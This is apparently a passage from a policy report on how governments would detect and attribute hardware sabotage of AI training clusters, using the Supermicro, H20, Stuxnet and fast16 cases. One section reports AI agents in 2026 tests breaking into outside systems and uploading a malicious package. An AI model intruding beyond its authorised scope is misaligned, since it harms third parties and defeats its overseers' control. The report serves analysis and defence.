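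A 10% increase in failures would become noticeable much sooner in a larger cluster. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 419 interruptions in about nine days. But a saboteur would need about six times as many tampered boards to cause the same percentage increase. Engineers can also look at which machines fail. If most of the failures come from one batch of boards, they know which boards to open, though the cause could still be a manufacturing defect rather than tampering.

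Hiding among ordinary interruptions limits what a saboteur can achieve. Despite its interruptions, Meta's cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than five and a half days out of 54. If the interruptions had been 10% more frequent, it would have lost about another half a day. No government would take large risks to delay a rival by half a day. To delay a rival by months, sabotage would have to either be much more conspicuous or spoil the model without stopping the machines.

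Silent data corruption, the engineers' name for wrong results that a chip doesn't report, matters here because of the second possibility. Meta attributed only six of its 419 interruptions to it, but that count includes only the cases somebody caught. In 2025 Meta's engineers put the rate of such faults at about one device in a thousand, which would mean around a hundred faulty chips in a cluster of 100,000. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues compared training on healthy machines with training on machines known to have the fault. Most of the errors were small, yet the models ended up with different weights, and in some cases the training loss, which measures how badly a model is doing, jumped.

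A company whose new model is disappointing has many explanations to consider before sabotage, including its own mistakes in choosing data or settings. *HAMLOCK* notes that the victim has to rule out a plausible ordinary failure, which is much harder than recognising a break-in. Investigators can take a very long time to identify such sabotage, as they did with fast16, malware described later in this report.

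### Four moments of discovery

In the invented case at the start, technicians found a strange component while replacing failed boards. If they had found it while unpacking a delivery instead, it would not have done anything yet, and the company would have lost only time. Officials could study it quietly and try to trace the shipment. At best, they would know what it could do, and they would have no behaviour to judge it by. Most would probably assume espionage, the purpose of nearly every hardware implant that governments have acknowledged or journalists have credibly described. If the part could only corrupt calculations, they would have a strong reason to think otherwise.

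Intruders often get into grid systems with stolen passwords, so there is no delivery to inspect. When a utility does find malicious code in new control equipment before installing it, officials can't point to years of repeated access, as they did with Volt Typhoon. They would probably still suspect wartime preparation because of what the equipment controls, but they would be relying more on past intrusions than on the discovery itself.

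The two kinds of access differ most when they are discovered in service and nothing has visibly gone wrong. A utility can often establish from its logs that an intruder came back repeatedly and switched nothing off. Officials can reasonably take that restraint as a sign that the intruder is waiting. An implant may leave no logs, so the AI company can't be sure that it has been inactive. It may have been copying secrets for a year or slightly damaging every model the company trained. It may also have been dormant, intended for one particular training run or for use when its owner makes a threat. The company is likely to provisionally assume espionage and to distrust everything the cluster has produced.

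An implant found after a large training run fails for no obvious reason may have nothing to do with the failure. A failed run prompts a much more thorough search than usual, which may turn up a listening device that had been there all along. Investigators should therefore test the connection before they blame the implant. The company can repeat part of the run from a saved copy, once with the suspect boards and once without. If the fault appears only with the suspect boards, and examining the implant shows how it causes the fault, sabotage becomes the best explanation. A preventive attack then becomes plausible for the first time, although the saboteur might instead have meant to corrupt the model for later use.

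Investigators can usually recognize sabotage of a power grid when it happens, but they may suspect sabotage of AI training for months without confirming it. When breakers open at dozens of substations within a short time, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, it doesn't look like wear and tear. Finding malicious access to the controls would convince most officials that they had been attacked, and they would then consider whether the attack was the start of something larger.

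In a crisis, officials would probably take newly discovered grid access as a sign that an attack was close. They could be right, since an intruder with working access can use it within minutes. They could also be wrong, because utilities search harder in a crisis and find old access that the rival obtained for another purpose or had forgotten. The date of the first login is therefore more informative than the date of discovery. Officials have much more reason to be alarmed if the intruder first got in last week than if the access is four years old.

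An implant built into the silicon can't be a response to a crisis that began last week, because the chips took months to manufacture and install. Sabotaging training would also do little to help a rival in a short war, since a model still in training isn't guiding any weapons. Both facts should make officials less likely to see the implant as part of an imminent attack, unless the same cluster also runs finished models for the military. But officials may not have time to establish any of this. An AI company can't remove an implant from its chips overnight the way a utility can reset its passwords, so a government that suspects the cluster may have to either shut it down or keep using it without being able to trust it.

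## What supply-chain origin reveals about who did it

The boards in the hypothetical AI company's servers passed through four firms in three countries. Someone at one of those firms, or someone who handled the boards in transit, could have added the strange component. Investigators can therefore list suspects before they understand what the component does. A utility that finds an intruder logged in with a stolen password has no such list, because the intruder could have connected from almost anywhere.

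### From chip design to data centre

Engineers usually design an AI chip by combining their own circuits with ready-made blocks from other firms, and a saboteur at any of these firms could add something that ends up in every finished chip. Someone at the factory that makes the chips could also alter the design before production. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

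The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, and contractors build the boards into servers and load the firmware. Tampering becomes easier at this stage, because adding a part to a board doesn't require a chip factory. The servers then pass through freight companies, customs, warehouses and sometimes resellers. After installation, technicians bring in spare parts for as long as the cluster runs.

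Somebody who tampers with hardware early in the supply chain can reach many machines but has little control over who receives them. Near the end of the chain, an attacker can reach fewer machines but can see the customer's name on the box. Investigators can use this difference to work out where the tampering happened. If every board of one model has the extra part, including boards in hospitals and banks, somebody probably added it during design or manufacture. If only one customer's boards have it, whoever added it probably knew where they were going.

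### Three routes for tampering

A state can plant hardware implants most easily if the manufacturer is complicit. The best-documented example is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. Buying a company is slow and expensive, but each rigged machine then adds almost no cost. Few governments could do this with AI hardware, since most of the leading makers of chips, memory and boards are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China. A company that cooperates also risks losing its foreign customers, so its government may have to compel it.

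A state can also compromise a manufacturer without its knowledge by bribing a factory manager, placing an agent on the staff, or hacking the company's computers to alter its firmware. Hacking is the cheapest of these, and a state with capable hackers can do it wherever the factory is. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had slipped malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, an American software firm, and that as many as 18,000 customers had installed them. Changing a physical part is much harder from abroad, because somebody has to do it in the factory, and recruiting that person may take months or years. The factory's host government has a large advantage because it can threaten managers with inspections or arrest.

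Interception means tampering with finished equipment on its way to the customer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document describing how the agency's staff intercepted servers and routers bound for foreign targets, installed implants at a secret location, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed employees opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Cisco said it had not cooperated, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. One implant, in equipment for Syria's state telecoms company, connected back to the NSA after several months and gave the agency more access than it had expected.

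Intercepting a shipment takes less preparation than infiltrating a factory, and many more states can attempt it, because a shipment may cross several countries, each with its own customs officers. But interception is hard to do on a large scale. An intelligence service can open a few crates unnoticed, but opening tens of thousands of servers would delay the delivery enough to make the customer suspicious. If investigators find the same implant throughout a large cluster, it was more likely installed at the factory than in transit.

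The United States has reportedly intercepted AI servers too, but to catch smugglers. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro equipment containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Windows Central noted that the trackers went into shipments at high risk of illegal diversion, not into goods sent directly to China. A tracker doesn't affect the chips' calculations, but a Chinese technician who found one inside a server might not recognise it as a customs measure.

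Smuggling makes interception easier because smuggled servers pass through middlemen who have good reason not to keep records, and the buyer can hardly ask the manufacturer to check them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. Iran had a similar problem with equipment it bought through intermediaries to get round sanctions. According to an Iranian vice-president, it found explosives in centrifuge equipment bought this way.

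### The Supermicro reports

Bloomberg's disputed 2018 report alleged that Chinese military operatives bribed or threatened managers at subcontractors' factories in China to get spy chips added to boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The boards supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Later that year Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware.

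Bloomberg published a second report in February 2021 with different allegations. Bloomberg said that in 2010 the Pentagon had found Supermicro servers sending information about military networks to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines. It also said Intel had traced a 2014 breach to a firmware update from Supermicro's website. American officials had supposedly kept quiet to study what China was doing. Supermicro rejected this account too and said the government had never contacted it about any such investigation.

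Official secrecy could explain why agencies confirmed nothing, but it doesn't easily explain why Apple and Amazon issued such specific denials, since they would face serious legal trouble for lying to their investors. Nobody has publicly produced a tampered board. The allegations remain unproven, and the 2018 version is harder to believe because, with so many boards allegedly in so many companies, an independent expert should have been able to examine at least one.

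If Bloomberg was right, American spy agencies traced the tampering to China through intercepted communications and informants there and in Taiwan, rather than from the boards themselves. Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day of the first report, before any of this was settled.

### How investigators trace software intruders

Investigators of software intrusions usually have more to compare. They look for reused code, the servers and internet addresses the intruders work through, and habits such as working hours, favourite tools and choice of victims. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a hacking group to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. Part of its evidence was that in 97% of the 1,905 connections it observed, the intruders used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese.

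Intruders can hide or fake such clues. Volt Typhoon rarely used malware and connected through hijacked routers, so investigators had to rely more on its habits. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their malware resemble North Korean code. The security company Kaspersky showed that part of the resemblance was forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

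Most hacking groups break into more than one network. Each new victim gives investigators another chance to catch a mistake, and Volt Typhoon has had hundreds of victims. With a hardware implant, investigators may have only one object and nothing to compare it to. They could examine its workmanship and trace its parts, but anyone can buy common electronic parts.

An implant provides evidence that a stolen password can't, because somebody had to handle the component, or get into the computers of a company that did, between its manufacture and its installation. Serial numbers, factory records and shipping papers can narrow down where and when that happened. Investigators may then be able to question employees, or find a shipment that spent three unexplained days in a warehouse. If the implant sends data out, they can also trace where the data goes, much as they would with malware.

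A government that finds Volt Typhoon's habits in a utility's logs may be confident within days that China is responsible. Tracing a hardware component through four firms in three countries would probably take months, and would require help from foreign companies and governments, one of which might be the culprit.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems without orders from any government, which gave software intrusions another plausible explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a larger incident in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing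 AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

A utility that finds an intruder in its network now has to consider whether the break-in came from a company's test that went wrong. It can rule this out for a long campaign like Volt Typhoon's, which began years before such agents existed. A single recent break-in is harder to judge, especially if the intruder explored the network quickly and left no sign of its purpose. The company running the test may not know about the break-in, so its denial would not rule out a test.

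A physical implant can hardly be an AI agent's accident, because people have to solder the extra part onto the board and must mean to do it. Tampered firmware may be an exception. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which other people could have installed it. An agent that got into a board maker's computers might similarly alter firmware, which the maker could then ship to customers without anyone having planned an operation against them. No such case appears to have been reported.

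A victim can be nearly certain that someone added a component deliberately but have little idea who was responsible. That certainty could make officials more hostile towards whichever state they come to suspect, because they would have no innocent explanation for the component.

### Chinese parts in American data centres

An American AI company that found a hardware implant would almost certainly suspect China first. Chinese factories make nearly all the circuit boards for AI chips, including Nvidia's, according to EMSNow's *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns*, which reproduces a CNBC story. The American share of global circuit board production has fallen from 30% to 4%, according to China Money Network's (2026) summary of the same story. Members of Congress have proposed a 25% tax credit for buyers of American boards and $3 billion for the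 factories that make them. The Defense Department already requires most of the circuit boards it buys to come from domestic plants, but commercial data centres have no such rule.

Data centres also depend on China for power equipment. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The study found that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical data-centre components, and specifically discussed Chinese generators and transformers. Its researchers claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of service for six months to a year. Gladstone withheld the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

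The study also warned that China might delay replacement parts if it thought the United States was close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Many of these parts already had waiting lists of several years, so a further delay would look like an ordinary shortage. Because China could slow the construction of American clusters without hiding anything in the equipment, it has less need to risk an implant if its only aim is delay.

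IAPS recommends that governments identify which components come from China and then move production to more trusted places. It considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky, but warns that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Moving a factory out of China would remove the Chinese government's easiest access to the hardware, but it wouldn't prevent interception or stop hackers from altering firmware from abroad.

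### What a country of manufacture proves

Because Chinese boards are so common, finding an implant on one is very weak evidence of who put it there. Suppose 95% of AI boards come from China, and officials start out thinking that China and some other state are equally likely to be responsible. Assume also that China would tamper only with Chinese boards, while the other state would tamper with shipments at random and so get a Chinese board 95% of the time. Learning that the board is Chinese should raise the officials' estimate of Chinese responsibility from 50% to only about 51%. If 30% of boards came from China, the same discovery would raise it to about 77%.

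Where the tampering happened is much better evidence of who did it than where the part was made. If the factory has kept samples from the same batch and they contain the implant too, somebody added it before shipping. China's government can get into a Chinese factory far more easily than its rivals can. If officials think tampering inside the factory is five times as likely if China is responsible than if it isn't, this evidence alone would raise their estimate of the chance that China did it from 50% to about 83%. They would still need to consider whether another country's intelligence service had recruited someone at the factory.

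In past cases, a device's brand has been a poor guide to who tampered with it. The typewriters that Soviet intelligence bugged in Moscow were American products, and the company that sold the CIA's rigged encryption machines was Swiss. In September 2024 pagers with a Taiwanese brand name exploded across Lebanon. The brand's owner said that a Hungarian firm had made them under licence, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The Cisco equipment is a partial exception, because a foreign customer who found the NSA's implant and blamed the United States would have been right, although Cisco itself was probably not involved.

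These operations were all exposed, so they may not be typical, but they fit the incentives. A government that tampers with its own country's exports puts a whole industry at risk, whereas tampering with another country's goods directs suspicion elsewhere. A third state might even choose a Chinese board so that Washington would blame Beijing.

The country of manufacture is most useful for identifying who was responsible when an implant involves changes to silicon or to a whole production run of boards. Very few states can arrange such changes, and the host government can do so most easily, so the country of manufacture may be the best lead investigators have. It is very weak evidence when the implant is a single altered board or a piece of tampered firmware.

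Public judgement is unlikely to follow these distinctions. Patterson (2024), in *Ex-DoD Official Says Chinese-Made PCBs Plague U.S. Systems*, reported that Al Shaffer, a former senior Pentagon official, believed Chinese circuit boards in American power grids and military systems probably give China kill switches for use in a war. Shaffer argued that a grid can't do without foreign boards and that an adversary could control it if those boards had a remote trigger. His argument is a reason to worry about buying the boards, but it isn't evidence that the triggers exist. If technicians did find a strange part on a Chinese board, many people who already believed in the kill switches would take it as proof.

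Governments can reasonably reject equipment on suspicion alone, because a mistake costs them only money, but an accusation that might lead to retaliation needs better evidence. Officials who have spent years warning about Chinese components may find it hard to apply that higher standard when a compromised one turns up. They may also infer the implant's purpose from what they already believe about China's aims. An official who thinks of Volt Typhoon would tend to suspect preparation for war, while one who thinks of stolen trade secrets would tend to suspect espionage. A mistake about who was responsible could therefore easily lead to a mistake about purpose.

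### China's summons of Nvidia over the H20

China has a similar problem with American chips, and in 2025 it publicly questioned one of them, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American export limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April, then reversed the decision in July.

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors, which manufacturers could use to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data. It said people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips instead. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents.

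The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), referred to serious security problems but didn't describe a backdoor that anyone had found. It relied on US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and on unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

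American politicians did propose tracking chips. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters about plans for a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In May Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks.

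Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company added that they should not have such controls, a message aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'* quotes David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, calling backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

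A Chinese official had little reason to rely on this denial, since a company that was secretly helping its government would have issued the same one. But the regulator's case was weak too. The existence of technology that could track a chip doesn't show that anyone has used it, and a lawmaker who wants to require a feature presumably thinks it isn't yet in use.

### Why Beijing treated it as regulation

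China treated the H20 as a regulatory and security matter and did not accuse the United States of an attack. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the summons was meant to protect Chinese users' networks and data. The regulator summoned Nvidia under laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. A summons under these laws isn't normally a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000.

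The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal security review. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed one, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Nvidia avoided that, but over the following weeks Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged using it for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia later stopped making the chip.

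Security may not have been Beijing's main concern. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry and no longer trusted Washington to keep supplying American chips. A backdoor scare helped with both because it gave companies a reason other than quality to buy Chinese chips. The United States did something similar in 2019 when it banned Huawei's routers over fears of backdoors, a parallel Asia Times drew in its coverage of the H20.

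The case is limited evidence of how China would react to a real implant. Nobody had found one, and Congress was publicly debating the features in dispute. Beijing could remove the risk by telling companies not to buy the chip, and an accusation of sabotage might have ended the trade talks then under way. If technicians had found a hidden shutdown circuit in a working Chinese cluster, Beijing would have found it much harder to deal with the problem by asking Nvidia for documents.

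Remote shutdown would be of little use for espionage and would better suit a threat held in reserve or preparation for war. Yet the Chinese regulator's officials spoke mostly about users' data, which suggests that a government worried about sabotage can use the milder language of espionage to avoid a confrontation.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

The same pattern continued with the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider export licences for it case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Beijing responded by telling its customs officers not to let the chips in, according to heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*. It later relaxed this somewhat, and AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000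 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why.

The tracking proposal has come close to becoming law. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

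*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Faisal doesn't mention Foster's earlier idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, the part closest to the remote shutdown that Beijing feared.

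Without waiting for the law, Nvidia developed optional software that can show which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

Beijing's public objections are still about trade. When Senate leaders moved in July to include the Chip Security Act and two other export bills in the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its statement accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology but did not describe tracking as an attack.

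If the bill passes, some American chips abroad may carry a publicly known tracking function. Chinese engineers who find it will already know who put it there and what it is officially for, but they will have to decide whether it does more than the law requires. A hidden shutdown command could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary code around it, so even harmless tracking code may look suspicious, especially in smuggled servers that others could have altered.

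## What a narrow target tells the victim

Investigators who can't establish who tampered with a component may still learn how selective the tampering was. A selective tool seems to reveal what its maker cared about. But people call a tool "narrow" for three reasons, and a tool can be narrow in one way and broad in another.

### Placement, trigger and spread

Placement is which machines the intruder gets the tool into. The trigger is the set of conditions under which the tool acts. Spread is how far the harm reaches when it acts.

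Access to power grids is usually broad in all three ways. Volt Typhoon had hundreds of victims, from water utilities to universities. Hackers linked to Iran have been attacking industrial controllers at water and energy companies in the United States and Britain, and have moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026). The only trigger for a stolen password is its holder's decision to use it. If that person opens the breakers at a substation, the hospital loses power along with the military base.

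An implant meant only for AI training would by definition have a narrow trigger, but it could be placed in anything from one intercepted shipment to every copy of a chip. The harm would fall mostly on one company, which would lose time or end up with a worse model. The harm would spread further if the company failed to notice and sold the damaged model to others.

### How Stuxnet's trigger gave away its purpose

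Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, also spread to computers outside the plant, but it interfered with industrial equipment only where it found a particular arrangement of controls. Security companies discovered it in 2010 after some of the computers outside the plant crashed.

At first, Symantec's researchers couldn't tell what equipment Stuxnet was meant to affect. In a post accompanying the company's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, one of them wrote that the code didn't show whether it was controlling a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt, and asked outside experts for help. A Dutch specialist in industrial networks supplied the missing information. In November 2010 Symantec announced that Stuxnet looked for frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, from two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. The converters had to be running at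 between 807 and 1,210 hertz, which few industrial processes need. The United States controls exports of efficient converters that go above 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. According to the Iran Times, the plant also had to have at least 33 converters from the two manufacturers.

Each condition narrowed the possible targets. The speed ruled out conveyor belts, the manufacturer in Tehran pointed to a plant in Iran, and the number of converters pointed to a large one. Even so, Albright and Stricker (2010) warned in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that such converters had many other uses and that the finding did not by itself identify the target. Ralph Langner, a control-systems expert whose team had concluded that the target was Iran's nuclear programme, later recalled that for months nobody wanted to believe it.

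The case became much stronger once researchers compared the code with the plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an older and more complex part of Stuxnet that attacked the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. This code took over only controllers whose configuration matched its target. At Natanz, each of these controllers managed up to six groups of 164 centrifuges.

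Stuxnet's trigger was better evidence of what the attackers wanted than the damage was. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggested that Stuxnet might be the reason. But Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, and Langner noted that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had a different cause. An AI company may likewise never be able to tell sabotage from ordinary failures. But if it has the implant and can work out the trigger, it may be able to judge the attackers' intent without measuring the damage.

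### fast16

In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, described a sabotage tool that secretly changed the results of high-precision calculations (*fast16*, 2026). The tool's developers had compiled its main parts in the summer of 2005.

The name fast16 had been public since 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One leaked file listed other hackers' tools that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, so that the operators and those hackers could avoid interfering with each other. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found a copy of the tool in 2019 on a public website for checking suspicious files. He and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually understood it with the help of AI after years of trying, according to Zero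 Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

fast16 copied itself from one Windows computer to others on the same network, and then checked each program that the computers loaded. It left almost all of them alone. If a program matched enough of its 101 rules, fast16 altered the program's arithmetic in memory, which produced small but consistent errors. Engineers who doubted a result might repeat the calculation on another computer, but fast16 would probably have spread there too and would give them the same wrong answer.

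SentinelOne tested the rules on a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs Fast16 was looking for. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of the patterns. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings, and MOHID, which models the movement of water. SentinelOne couldn't tell what the altered calculations were for, but thought the errors might slow down research, wear out engineered systems or even contribute to a catastrophe. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from the same month, found that the mathematics was tailored to one particular physical process. Reversemode guessed that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was, but had no solid evidence about the target.

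In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target, along with a similar program, AUTODYN, and worked out much more of the trigger. Fast16 acted only during full simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material had passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and reaches 30 only when the explosives in a nuclear bomb compress it. At that point fast16 began to lower figures such as the pressure in the uranium. Zero Day reports that this was probably meant to convince engineers that a working bomb design had failed. Symantec was less sure how they would have reacted, since an expert might have noticed that the figures were inconsistent.

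These findings gave researchers a much better understanding of the trigger, which changed the most likely explanation of the tool's purpose even though the code was the same. In April it was reasonable to fear that somebody had wanted bridges or machines to collapse, but by the end of May the best explanation was an attempt to delay a nuclear weapon. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, told Zero Day that the false results would probably have wasted the engineers' time and lowered their morale, and that he highly doubted they had caused any real equipment to explode.

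The sabotage also seems to have depended on spying. fast16 had separate rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software. Its developers added rules for at least one older version after covering a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had blamed the newer version for their bad results and gone back to the older one. Symantec's researchers suspect that the developers received fresh intelligence whenever the engineers switched versions. An investigator who had found only the intelligence gathering would have called it espionage and missed that it was meant to support sabotage.

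### How firmly the facts are established

Researchers can read in fast16's code which programs it targeted and what kind of simulation it looked for, so the evidence is strongest on those points. The target country is less certain. Zero Day says that nuclear experts are sure it was Iran, but Albright, whom it quotes in support, could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He favours Iran because of the date, the access the developers needed and the focus on uranium. Publications also show that people in Iran were using both programs at the time.

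There is less evidence about who made fast16. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the tool almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, while Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely source. The main clue is the leaked NSA list, which shows that the agency knew about fast16. The list's relaxed wording suggests that the tool was American or an ally's, but doesn't show which. No government appears to have claimed fast16, and nobody has publicly established that it fooled any engineers.

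SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet is misleading because it is based on when Stuxnet was discovered. Stuxnet's developers were already working on it in 2005 and got it into Iran in 2007. If the same countries were behind both, fast16 was probably part of the same campaign to slow Iran down and bring it back to negotiations.

### How closely fast16 resembles sabotaged training

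fast16 is the nearest known parallel to sabotaged AI training. In both cases the target is a long calculation that matters to a government, the computers keep running, and the people who get a disappointing result are likely to blame their own work. SentinelOne considers fast16 an early example of sabotage against very expensive computing of national importance. It doesn't mention AI, but training a leading model fits that description.

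Because fast16 was software, a defender who found it could delete it, whereas a company with tampered chips might have to replace them. But fast16 could also copy itself onto the computer that an engineer used to check a result, and a change to a chip can't spread that way. Hardware sabotage could therefore be easier to expose, because a company could repeat part of its training on another supplier's chips and compare the results. The comparison would be reliable unless somebody had tampered with those chips too.

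The makers of fast16 also had an easier calculation to corrupt, because a simulated explosion has a right answer and they knew which way to skew it. Small errors in a training run, which has no single right answer, may make little difference to the finished model. A saboteur who wanted to set a rival back by months would need either to introduce larger errors, which engineers would be more likely to notice, or to know a great deal about how the rival trained its models.

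fast16's trigger also identified work that few people would defend. Hardly anyone simulates the compression of uranium by explosives for a civilian reason. The later nuclear deal with Iran specifically barred it from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) points out. Governments have no comparable agreement against training AI models, which companies do for thousands of ordinary purposes. A trigger that responds to training shows only that somebody wanted to interfere with the making of AI, and leaves open which uses of AI worried them.

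### Antiy's reading

The Chinese security company Antiy published its own interpretation, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, within days of SentinelOne's report. It argues that fast16 was a military operation and not intelligence gathering, based largely on American definitions. US military doctrine separates using computer access to collect information from using it to attack, and counts manipulating data as a form of attack. An NSA framework from 2018 similarly distinguishes monitoring or copying data from modifying, denying or destroying it. Because fast16 modified results, Antiy concludes that it counts as an attack under the Americans' own rules.

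Antiy is right that fast16 was not for espionage, since its main component changed results and did not collect them. But that doesn't show it was military, because intelligence agencies also carry out sabotage, and the definitions classify what a tool does, not which part of a government ordered it. They also can't distinguish a preventive attack from the first attack of a war.

Antiy wrote before Symantec identified the trigger, and parts of its account now look wrong. It believed fast16 targeted nuclear engineering, buildings and water management together, and warned that bridges and dams might fail years later. A Chinese company had good reason to worry about this, since one of SentinelOne's three candidate targets was Chinese building software. Symantec acknowledged that some of the rules might belong to other programs, but everything it found pointed to explosions.

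Antiy also has interests in the matter. It sells security products, says openly that it has a political stance, and treats American responsibility for fast16 as a fact. It accuses SentinelOne of timing the report to intimidate Iran during a period of high tension, and of winning US government contracts by criticising Chinese companies. The two firms had quarrelled before, when a SentinelOne researcher objected that Antiy applied its special term for the most capable hackers only to Americans. Antiy's argument about function could still be right, and the company praised SentinelOne's technical work. But Antiy doesn't speak for the Chinese government, so its article is only weak evidence of how Beijing would interpret corrupted calculations in one of its own clusters. The article does show that a Chinese analyst can conclude that malware is a military attack because it changes results, without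 knowing which results it changes.

### Whether an implant can single out training

fast16 could recognise a simulated bomb because the physics is so unusual. Training an AI model is much harder to tell apart from other work, since the same chips do much the same arithmetic when they train a chatbot, answer its users' questions or forecast the weather. Training does have some distinctive features, such as the repeated adjustment of a model's weights over weeks, and a trigger might be able to look for them. But companies now do part of their training by having a model produce answers and rewarding the good ones. Producing answers is also what a finished model does for its users, so the boundary between training and inference is blurred even for the people who run the cluster.

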